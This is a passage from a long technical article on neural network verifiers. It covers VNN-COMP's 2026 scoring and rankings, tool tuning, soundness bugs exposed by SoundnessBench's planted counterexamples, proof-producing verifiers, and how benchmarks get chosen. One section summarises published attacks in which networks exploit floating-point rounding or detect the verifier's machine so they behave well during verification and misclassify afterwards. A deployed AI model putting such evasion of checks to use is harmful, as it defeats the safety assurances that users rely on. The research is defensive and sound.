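Because each tool's points are divided by the best tool's points, an error also lowers the final score much more on a small benchmark. One mistake took 1.4 points off the final score on safeNLP, which has 1,080 questions, and 28.3 on SoundnessBench, which has 60. α,β-CROWN's only error in the regular track was on SoundnessBench, where it had 59 correct answers and Vibecheck had 53. Without the penalty, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 there and Vibecheck 89.8. With it, α,β-CROWN scored 83.0 and Vibecheck 100, which cut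 α,β-CROWN's overall lead from about 93 points to 65.

A correct answer is worth more in a small benchmark than in a large one. The VGGNet16 benchmark has only 18 questions, all about a large image classifier. One more proof there added 5.6 points to a tool's score, as much as 60 more correct answers on safeNLP. A team with a month to spare would therefore usually gain more by supporting another small benchmark than by improving slightly on a large one.

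### The 2026 standings

| Place | Tool | Score | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
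| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines two kinds of failure, false proofs and faulty counterexamples, though faulty counterexamples are less dangerous to a user. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, made its counterexamples faulty, so Agate may have found many real violations but reported them incorrectly.

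The ranking depends on how many benchmarks a tool scores on, as well as how many questions it answers correctly. Bright answered 57 more questions than NNV but finished two places lower, because it entered only 11 benchmarks while NNV scored on 19. In a more extreme case in 2023, FastBATLLNN, a verifier for one special type of network, came last despite getting the full 100 points on the only benchmark it could enter.

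α,β-CROWN has won every year since the first ranking in 2021. Although the competition takes place alongside CAV, the winner grew largely out of machine-learning research. Its team names seven methods as the basis of the tool, and at least five of them appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR. Tools with closer ties to formal methods have also done well. Marabou, whose team includes Reluplex's lead author Guy Katz, came second in 2023, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came second in 2024. Neither used a GPU in those years.

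Since then the leading tools have become more alike. According to the reports for 2023, 2025 and 2026, the best performers combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The scoring may have encouraged this by favouring methods that work on many large networks within a few minutes. Or the combination may be the best one available, in which case developers would have adopted it without a competition.

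The winner's lead has also shrunk. In 2023 the runner-up, Marabou, had 64% of α,β-CROWN's score, and in 2026 the runner-up, Vibecheck, had 97%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, as a later section describes.

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic verifier, which makes it a useful baseline for the others. It tries an attack and then incomplete bound propagation, without any branch and bound. It still answered 46% of the regular track correctly. It scored 99.3 on a malware classification benchmark, so that benchmark can no longer separate strong verifiers from simple ones.

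### Tuning and competition versions

A modern verifier is a collection of methods with many settings, and the organisers let teams choose different settings for each benchmark. In 2022, the developers of MN-BaB, which came second, chose its mode by hand for each benchmark or type of network. Teams could in effect tune for single networks too, by having the tool recognise a network from its statistics.

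In 2023, NNV's developers used the same procedure on every benchmark and finished sixth of seven. In 2024, they tailored it to each benchmark and came fifth of eight (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). They have continued to tailor it since and came fifth of 13 in 2026. The tool also improved over these years, so the tailoring may explain only part of the rise.

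A tool can place highly without tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs none, and it came second in 2025. But the same developers came last of eight in 2024 and fourth of 13 in 2026.

Brix and colleagues defend tuning because it lets teams show the best their tools can do. They also acknowledge that users would have to find good settings for a new network without the developers' knowledge. They propose restricting tuning on some benchmarks, or testing tools on randomly generated networks as well as random questions, to give developers a reason to automate the choice of settings. The reports for 2023, 2025 and 2026 all list less tuning as an idea for future competitions, but the organisers have not yet adopted it.

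The ranked program also differs from the one most people use. Every year since 2022, the α,β-CROWN team has published a separate competition version and told users to choose the main version for anything except reproducing the results. MN-BaB's developers did the same in 2022. Freezing a copy helps reproducibility because the main version keeps changing. But users who download the main version get a program that the organisers did not test, possibly without the settings that helped the competition version win.

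Version records are not always reliable either. NeuralSAT's entries in the 2025 and 2026 reports give the same version identifier. Either the team entered an unchanged program or nobody updated the entry, and a reader trying to reproduce the 94 errors can't tell which from the report.

### Publishing by taking part

Until 2025, the written credit a team received was a short description in the competition's annual report. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of competition papers in the SAIV proceedings. Developers of NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox wrote the first ones. The idea comes from SV-COMP, a long-running competition for tools that verify ordinary software. According to the VNN-COMP website, the 2026 papers could be four to six pages long.

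Teams do not need a good result to publish. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gave a tentative timetable in which competition papers were due on May 15, authors would hear the decision on May 25, and the organisers would start running the tools on June 30. On that schedule, reviewers would decide before they could know how a tool would perform. SobolBox came last in 2025, and its paper appeared in the same proceedings as the leading tools' papers.

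The chance to publish a short paper is a sensible way to attract participants. Preparing an entry takes a lot of engineering, such as supporting the file formats and many types of network, which would hardly count as a contribution at ICML or NeurIPS. The paper gives a doctoral student something to show for that work, and gives other researchers a citable account of a tool that may have changed a lot since its last full paper.

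However, the review is less independent than at a normal conference. In 2025 the programme committee for these papers consisted of members of the tool teams. They know the subject better than almost anyone, but they were judging their rivals, and they all benefit if competition papers become an accepted kind of publication. Ten days is also too short to check a soundness argument thoroughly. A competition paper is therefore better evidence that a team took part than that its verifier is sound.

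### The case for the competition and its critics

The organisers say they hold VNN-COMP to establish standard formats, make tools easier to compare, direct attention to important problems and bring researchers together. The standard formats have clearly worked. Before they existed, anyone comparing ten verifiers might have had to translate each network and property several times. Now a researcher can reuse the files and the teams' installation scripts.

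VNN-COMP's most valuable feature is probably that each tool's own developers choose its settings. Every team has an incentive to tune its tool well, which addresses the problem of badly tuned baselines that distorted comparisons of certified-training methods. The organisers then run all the tools themselves and publish the results files and scoring scripts.

Much of the criticism comes from the organisers. Brix and colleagues accept that the scoring favours tools that support every benchmark. They consider this a useful incentive to write general software, but worry that it deters newcomers. Of the 18 teams that registered in 2022, only 11 submitted a tool. Brix and colleagues suspect that many of the others could not spare the effort to support so many formats and networks. Participation fell to seven teams in 2023 and had recovered to 11 teams with 13 tools by 2026, although several of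 the new tools are at an early stage or deliberately simple.

The results are also a poor measure of progress from year to year. The benchmarks change, and developers optimise their tools for the current set, so running a 2026 tool on the 2022 benchmarks would not be a fair test. Scores also can't be compared across years because they depend on the best competitor. For example, ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark lowered α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5 without any change in what α,β-CROWN could do. Brix and colleagues proposed keeping one difficult benchmark from each year as a fixed reference, and the 2026 report still lists this as a future idea.

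The competition also scores different kinds of guarantee equally. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox can report a proof after sampling. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. A proof from any of these tools earns 10 points if nobody refutes it, so a team gets no extra points for making its guarantee stronger. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

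The people who run the competition also take part in it. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belonged to teams with a tool in the ranking. Some sponsors also have an interest. CEA-List, which develops PyRAT, and MathWorks, whose MATLAB software NNV and CORA require, helped pay for the 2025 competition. In a small field it would be hard to find organisers who understand the tools and have no connection to any of them. Automated runs and public results make favouritism easier to detect, but the organisers still influence the rules, such as how large a penalty should be or whether a score can fall below zero.

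## Do these rewards make a verifier's "proved" trustworthy?

These rewards make a verifier's "proved" trustworthy only to a limited extent. Papers and competition entries earn credit for proving more properties, while a false proof usually has no consequences for the verifier's developers until someone finds a counterexample. Researchers who built tests with known answers found false proofs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the regular winner of VNN-COMP. Rounding is a separate problem that affects even verifiers without bugs. Most verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a computer rounds its calculations and so behaves slightly differently.

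Verifiers could deal with most bugs by writing out each proof for a small independent program to check. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, but VNN-COMP does not require it.

### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

Suppose nine verifiers time out on a question and a tenth reports a proof. If nobody finds a counterexample, VNN-COMP accepts the proof. The tenth verifier may have reached a true conclusion through a faulty calculation, so the bug goes unnoticed and later gives someone a false proof about another network. Or the property may be false, but the inputs that violate it are so rare that every attack misses them. A new verifier can impress people most by solving hard questions like this one, where no other verifier has an answer to compare with its own.

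For example, in 2023 Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for 100% of the questions in the α,β-CROWN team's vision-transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample for any of them, so Marabou received no penalty.

The α,β-CROWN team later found that these results were unsound, according to a footnote in Brix and colleagues' report. On this benchmark, Marabou first computed limits on the network's values and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi. The networks multiply computed values, which makes the problem harder than the linear ones that ReLU networks produce. Gurobi sometimes returned "no solution" where the developers expected a counterexample, and Marabou then reported the property as proved.

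A rival team that knew the benchmark well found this error, and the scoring rules would not have revealed it. The same uncertainty applies to ACT's 2026 proofs on this benchmark.

### Planting counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided the need to search for counterexamples by planting their own. They built each network in four steps:

1. They generated 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and assigned each to one of two classes.
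2. For half of the inputs, they picked a point within the allowed distance $\varepsilon$ to serve as the counterexample. It lay near the edge of the allowed region, with every number changed by at least 98% of $\varepsilon$.
3. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points and to resist attacks everywhere else.
4. They attacked the finished network and discarded every planted case in which an attack found a counterexample. One of the attacks restarted 1,000 times and took 5,000 steps each time.

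The two training goals conflict because training against attacks tends to remove the planted errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore made two changes. They stopped increasing the wrong class's lead at a planted point once it reached 0.01, since a larger lead makes the point easier to find, and they trained on the results of the 300 most recent attacks instead of only the latest. In a test on four settings, no counterexample stayed hidden when they used only the latest attack. With both changes, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 stayed hidden.

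The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 ordinary questions, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per question. The table shows the number of false proofs, calculated from their percentages. Where α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT has two numbers, the result depended on whether the tool split the problem by the state of the network's units or by ranges of the input.

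| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

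PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither could handle the vision transformers. None of the tools reported a false proof on ordinary convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks. This is somewhat reassuring for certified training, where most papers use such convolutional networks.

Rerunning a faulty verifier would not have helped. α,β-CROWN repeated its false proofs with all five random seeds that Zhou and colleagues tried.

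### One bug in two verifiers

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, the public library from the machine-learning community, and auto_LiRPA handled average pooling incorrectly.

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the numbers inside it. The "stride" is how far the window moves each time. With the input 0, 4, 4, 0 and a window of two, a stride of 2 gives the averages 2 and 2. A stride of 1 also places the window over the two middle numbers, so the averages are 2, 4 and 2. auto_LiRPA handled every average-pooling layer as if the stride equalled the window size. In this simplified example, it would leave out the average of 4, and a verifier might then "prove" that no output exceeds 3.

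Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have shown two well-known tools agreeing on a false answer. Shared code saves developers a lot of work and gives more people a chance to notice mistakes, but it makes agreement between tools weaker evidence that their answer is correct. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition can call Gurobi, which creates a similar dependency.

Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from the interaction with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but the exact cause remained unknown.

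Two of SoundnessBench's authors, Zhouxing Shi and Huan Zhang, have worked on α,β-CROWN, and Zhang co-leads its team. They published bugs in their own tool, so there is little reason to suspect they designed the test to embarrass competitors. But the α,β-CROWN team also proposed the version that VNN-COMP uses, and knowing how the counterexamples were hidden could help find them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 questions, more than any other tool. Vibecheck, from a different group, found 39, so inside knowledge was evidently not essential.

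### How much does a clean result show?

A verifier with serious bugs can pass SoundnessBench. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the benchmark's networks. In one experiment, the tools randomly discarded some of the new cases each time they split a problem, and no false proof appeared until they discarded at least 38% of those cases. In another, the tools made their limits too narrow, and no false proof appeared until the limits had shrunk by at least 26%.

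The networks are also so hard to verify that many tools give no answer, and so can't give a wrong one. PyRAT made no false claims about the average-pooling networks, but it did not prove any of the ordinary questions about them either, so this is weak evidence that it is sound.

The competition's version of SoundnessBench tests less than the original because it leaves out average pooling, tanh and vision transformers. Every false proof that Zhou and colleagues found involved at least one of these. Ladner and colleagues describe the competition version as two networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU, and operations that rearrange the numbers. Most verifiers support these parts, so more teams can compete.

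SAT ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark with known answers, uses the connection between networks and logic puzzles from the Reluplex paper. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that do not, with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Each becomes a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so it also needs a way to reject values in between. Two ReLUs per input are enough, for example:

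$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1).$$

This is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive for every value in between. If the sum of these terms must be at most 0, only true-or-false inputs remain.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly in 2026. The benchmark also accounted for all of SuperSimple's penalties that year and the only one that CORA received, although some of these may have been for faulty counterexamples.

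VNN-COMP does not yet make full use of such benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues say that the organisers will explore using known answers as the ground truth, which implies that scoring still depended on counterexamples from participants. A tool could therefore wrongly report "proved" on a question with a planted counterexample and escape a penalty if no other tool found that counterexample.

Developers can also look for bugs without a counterexample. The ACT team runs a network on sample inputs and checks whether every value inside it falls within the limits the verifier computed. In the toy network from the start, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ can reach 2. If a buggy verifier gave it an upper limit of 1, running the network on $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ would expose the mistake even if the final property were true. This check takes little compute and could catch errors like the one in auto_LiRPA. It would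 miss mistakes elsewhere, such as a verifier that skips some of its cases. ACT still received penalties in 2026.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Computers usually store each number in a network with 32 bits, which is about seven significant digits, and round after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the consequences with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

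$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}.$$

With exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as $x$ increases. With 32-bit numbers, it sometimes does:

- For $x = 15$, the program computes $15/16 = 0.9375$.
- For $x \approx 15.00000286$, the denominator should be about 16.00000286. The computer cannot store that number and rounds it up to about 16.00000381.
- The result is about 0.93749994, slightly less than for the smaller input.

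A verifier that assumes real numbers could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, and the program would still violate the property.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two machines can therefore compute different outputs from the same network. ONNX files leave out many details of this kind, so the file alone doesn't specify exactly which program a verifier should check.

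Jia and Rinard turned such errors into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They searched for images that a network misclassifies even though a complete verifier had reported it robust around them. They also considered an attacker who chooses the network's design and weights. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed how such an attacker could build a network that a complete verifier wrongly reports as robust.

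A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the interval contains the exact output of the idealised network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness and argue that it is not enough. Practical soundness requires the interval to contain whatever the deployed program computes, even if the order of its operations varies from run to run. They proved that interval analysis and its variants do not guarantee this.

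Szász and colleagues then built networks that detect where they are running. A simple detector could add $10^8$, 1 and $-10^8$. If the verifier's machine gets 0 and the user's machine gets 1, the network can behave well during verification and misclassify inputs afterwards. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation, so developers cannot fix the problem just by rounding more carefully.

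Someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier should take these attacks seriously. For a network that its owner trained in the usual way, rounding normally changes the output only slightly. If a verifier proves that the correct class leads by at least 0.1, and rounding can change the lead by no more than 0.001, the proof still holds for the program. But verifiers normally stop once they have shown that the lead is above zero, and neither certified accuracy nor VNN-COMP's scoring rewards a larger margin. Manino and colleagues cite the earlier attacks as evidence that rounding differences can invalidate many existing proofs.

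### Verifying the program itself

Verifiers for ordinary software account for rounding because they analyse the code that will run. Manino and colleagues tested whether such tools can handle neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 verification tasks written in C, from single functions such as SoftSign to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They established the correct answers in advance, for example by construction or by testing every possible input.

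Eight leading software verifiers were tested with the settings their developers chose for the 2024 SV-COMP competition. On average, they answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the other 86% unanswered. On these averages, about one answer in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. Supplying the code for mathematical functions such as tanh, which many of the tools did not fully support, made little difference.

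Users therefore have no good option for verifying large networks. Tools like α,β-CROWN can handle them but mostly don't model how the deployed program rounds, while software verifiers model the rounding but fail on all but small examples. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks instead, which compute with a small set of whole numbers and avoid floating-point rounding.

### What counts as a counterexample?

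Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits. This allowed for harmless rounding differences, but it meant that a true property could be judged false.

The toy network $y = 2 - |x_1 + x_2|$ satisfies $y \ge 0$ when both inputs are between −1 and 1. If each input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, then $x_1 = x_2 = 1.0001$ gives $y = -0.0002$, an apparent counterexample. One verifier could prove the original property while another "disproved" the loosened version, and the organisers might accept both answers.

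For 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the original specification exactly. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the results:

| Result of the check | Points | Can it show that another tool's proof is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output satisfy the specification of a counterexample exactly | 10 | Yes |
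| Input satisfies it exactly, output only within $10^{-4}$ | 10 | No |
| Anything else | −150 | No |

This protects teams with correct proofs from penalties based on near misses. However, two contradictory answers can both earn points. In the toy example, a tool could submit $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ as a counterexample, which gives $y = 0$. A real counterexample must have $y < 0$, but this one is close enough to earn 10 points. A tool that proved the property also earns 10.

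Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so an "exact" counterexample is exact only for one program on one kind of machine, and a borderline case might change category on another computer. Fixing the software version at least lets other people repeat the decision.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier makes "proved" checkable by recording why each case contains no counterexample.

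For networks with ReLU, the method uses a result called Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, it is always possible to multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement. The toy network again shows how this works. A counterexample to $y \ge 0$ would need $y < 0$. In the case where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the network computes $y = 2 - x_1 - x_2$, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

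$$x_1 \le 1, \qquad x_2 \le 1, \qquad 2 < x_1 + x_2.$$

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives $x_1 + x_2 + 2 < x_1 + x_2 + 2$, which is impossible. The case where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ works the same way with the signs reversed. The complete proof is the split into two cases and three multipliers for each case.

An independent checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that the inequalities follow from the network and the property, and that each sum is impossible. It can do this with exact fractions, in far less code than a verifier needs. Its result does not depend on the verifier's search, GPU code or Gurobi being correct. If rounding makes the verifier record the wrong multipliers, the check fails, and the user gets an unconfirmed result instead of a false one.

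Omri Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof production to Marabou and presented it at FMCAD in 2022. On the ACAS Xu networks, they reported that it succeeded in almost all cases and added little running time. Their checker was an ordinary C++ program that could contain bugs, so in 2025 Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system in which programmers can also prove that their code is correct.

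Zhou and colleagues point out that a proof-producing version of one verifier cannot test the others. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer addressed this at NeurIPS 2025 with a proof format that different verifiers can share. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

The low overhead on the small ACAS Xu networks may not carry over to larger ones, because a search on an image classifier can produce far more cases. If a search ends with a million cases and each needs 10,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the proof takes up 80 gigabytes. A verifier can save space by recording only the list of cases, but the checker then has to rule out each case itself, which takes longer. Functions such as softmax and tanh need additional rules because they are not piecewise linear.

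Proof checking would have caught both kinds of error that SoundnessBench exposed. A checker that read the stride correctly would have rejected the faulty limits for average pooling and would not have accepted an unsupported "no solution" from Gurobi. But these proofs usually concern an idealised network that uses exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker would not protect users from the attacks of Szász and colleagues.

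### What other competitions require

SAT competitions compare programs that solve logic puzzles like those in the SAT ReLU benchmark. A claimed solution is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists was once as hard to confirm as a verifier's "proved". In 2013 the organisers introduced tracks that required solvers to prove such claims, and they later made proofs compulsory in the main track. An independent program checks each proof.

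SAT solvers had advantages that neural network verifiers lack. Their variables are either true or false, so rounding is not an issue. Most solvers also reason similarly, by deriving new clauses from old ones, which made it easier to agree on a common proof format. Still, checking a proof can take longer than solving the problem.

SV-COMP has a less strict system that may suit neural networks better for now. Software verifiers supply a "witness" with their answers. A witness for a bug describes how to make the program fail, while a witness for a proof lists facts that help another tool repeat the argument, such as a condition that holds every time a loop runs. Separate programs called validators try to confirm the answer. A witness for a proof is usually not a complete proof, so the validator has to do some of the proving itself. The validator may also contain bugs.

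SV-COMP's organisers also know the expected answer to each task, so they can penalise a false proof even when no other tool has found the bug. They deduct 32 points for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm. VNN-COMP deducts the same number of points for both errors, although a false proof is more dangerous to a user.

### Who rewards work on soundness?

Both machine-learning and formal-methods venues publish work on finding or preventing unsound verifier results. Zombori and colleagues published an attack on verifiers at ICLR, Szász and colleagues published one at ICML, and the shared proof format appeared at NeurIPS. Jia and Rinard published at a symposium on program analysis, and proof production for Marabou appeared at FMCAD. A researcher can therefore build a career on this work. Developers of a new verifier have less reason to use these methods, because neither CAV nor the main machine-learning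 conferences require checkable proofs of its results.

Competitions have adopted soundness tests more readily than proofs. SoundnessBench is in VNN-COMP's regular track, which means at least half of the participants voted for it. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of SV-COMP since 2026. There is some evidence that such tests improve the tools. Manino and colleagues report that most software verifiers improved dramatically on neural network code between 2023 and 2024, after the first NeuroCodeBench was released. The second version had a more moderate effect. Developers may have had other reasons to improve their tools too, but the timing suggests that many responded to the benchmark.

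Proofs require much more from developers. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal. They do not explain the delay, but it may be because few of the participating tools can produce proofs. Of the 13 tools in 2026, only NeuralSAT cites work on proof production in its entry, and Marabou did not take part. Requiring proofs that year would probably have excluded most tools or forced teams to rewrite the fast GPU code that helps them win. SobolBox could not have supplied proofs for the properties it "proves" by sampling.

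VNN-COMP could start with an optional reward, much as SAT competitions started with separate tracks. It could keep awarding 10 points for an unchecked proof and give 12 for one that an independent program confirms. Teams could begin with small ReLU networks such as ACAS Xu, where Isac and colleagues have shown that proof production is practical.

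## How have the rewards shaped which problems are studied?

The rewards have probably helped keep researchers on a few familiar problems, mainly one family of aircraft networks and a few datasets of small images. Results on a familiar problem are easier to publish because reviewers can easily compare them. But technical limits would have narrowed the choice of problems under any system of rewards. Verification is computationally hard, the usual file format could not express many properties until 2026, and most verifiers support only some kinds of network.

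### The familiar problems

Formal-methods papers repeatedly used the ACAS Xu networks from the Reluplex paper. Cordeiro and colleagues call these networks the oldest neural network verification benchmark. Each of the 45 networks has only five inputs and five outputs, with one output for each piece of advice to the pilot. VNN-COMP checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions.

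In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT answered all 186. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45, which appear to test the first property on each network. Reluplex had taken about 110 hours on older hardware to complete 41 proofs of that property.

Researchers still use the networks for new purposes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns a newer kind of property, which relates several runs or several networks to each other. Its experiments use ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR and a set of German traffic signs.

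Machine-learning papers settled on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet at a few values of $\varepsilon$. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, still uses the same values. The division between the machine-learning and formal-methods communities was never strict, since many formal-methods papers also test image classifiers.

### Why a familiar test pays

A researcher with a new verifier and two months before a deadline has less work to do on ACAS Xu than on a new problem. The ACAS Xu networks and properties are ready to download, other tools have published results on them, and reviewers know which questions are difficult. For a new problem, such as a controller for a pump, the researcher has to train the network, find properties that matter to an engineer, write them in a format that verifiers accept, and run the competing tools. If those tools fail, a reviewer may suspect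 that the researcher set them up badly. If the new verifier fails too, the researcher may have nothing to publish.

Many rival tools would not run. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, counted how many of eight complete verifiers were suitable for each type of image classifier. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each small window. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth functions that some networks use instead of ReLU.

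| Type of network | CPU verifiers (of 5) | GPU verifiers (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 3 |
| ReLU with max-pooling | 1 | 3 |
| Tanh | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 2 |

Even these numbers overstate how many verifiers work in practice. Marabou was the only CPU verifier for max-pooling, and it solved 5 of 500 questions. MN-BaB supports tanh in principle but solved none of the 1,200 questions about it, so a researcher who chose a tanh network could have had only one working baseline.

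### The same images, different networks

Results on the same images were not always comparable, because two papers could both report results on MNIST but use different networks, one of which might be much easier to verify. König found that researchers usually evaluated a verifier on a few benchmarks, often created for that one method, and did not clearly explain how they chose the baselines. Researchers claimed that several methods were the state of the art without comparing them directly with each other.

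König therefore collected 79 networks from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Sixty of them came from the repository of a single tool, ERAN, the predecessor of MN-BaB. König verified 100 images per network with each tool's default settings and a limit of one hour per question. The main analysis used $\varepsilon = 0.012$. The GPU verifiers solved the following numbers of questions about ReLU networks, out of 2,500 for each set of images:

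| Verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB (part of Oval) | 1,188 | 2,332 |

BaDNB was the best tool on CIFAR-10 but the worst on MNIST. Most of the solved CIFAR-10 questions had counterexamples, so its lead there mainly reflects how well it finds them, not how well it proves robustness.

König also measured what each verifier adds to the others. If $s(V)$ is the number of questions that at least one verifier in a set $V$ solves, the marginal contribution of a verifier $v$ is

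$$s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

Among the CPU tools on CIFAR-10, Marabou solved 400 questions and nnenum only 76. But other tools also solved all 400 of Marabou's, so its marginal contribution was 0, while nnenum's was 8. Two tools can also solve more questions than one in the same total time. Neurify solved 915 with an hour per question, while Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 with half an hour per question for each tool.

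This kind of contribution earns little credit in a paper or competition that counts solved questions. That may discourage researchers from building a specialised verifier, even one that would help users who can run several tools. The results are also specific to older versions and default settings, and some failures had mundane causes. For example, most of the MNIST questions that Neurify missed involved networks with an input shape it did not accept.

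### How VNN-COMP chooses its problems

Anyone can propose a benchmark for VNN-COMP, and the participants vote on the proposals. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. A benchmark with fewer votes enters the extended track, which is ranked separately, and one with no votes is not scored. Every benchmark in 2025 and 2026 received at least one vote.

The vote gives teams a reason to choose problems that their own tools can solve. Teams with a tool in the 2026 ranking also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven.

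Participants do not seem to vote only for benchmarks that favor their own tools. In 2026 they voted a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers into the regular track, and only three of the 13 tools scored any points on it. Several voters must have supported a problem that their own tools then failed to solve, unless many voters never submitted a tool. Only four tools scored on VGGNet16 and four on LSNC-ReLU, a flight-control benchmark. Some teams may have voted for these benchmarks because they wanted harder problems or hoped to support them in time.

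The regular track has grown quickly. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks and the extended track nine, according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. All 16 stayed in the regular track in 2026, and seven of the nine moved up to join them:

| Movement from 2025 to 2026 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the regular track | 16, including ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, safeNLP and cGAN |
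| Moved up to the regular track | Vision transformers, YOLO, VGGNet16, traffic signs, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, ReluSplitter |
| Stayed in the extended track | CCTSDB (a YOLO network) and Collins Aerospace |
| New in the regular track | Challenging Certified Training |
| New in the extended track | Adaptive cruise control, two new ACAS Xu benchmarks, Smart Turn |

The promotions may partly reflect a change of voters, since the number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13. The participants removed no benchmarks, which is more telling. A team that gets full marks on an old benchmark has no reason to vote against it, because it is worth as many points as a difficult new one. Nine tools got full marks on LinearizeNN in 2026, so that benchmark did not separate them.

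### New problems, often simplified

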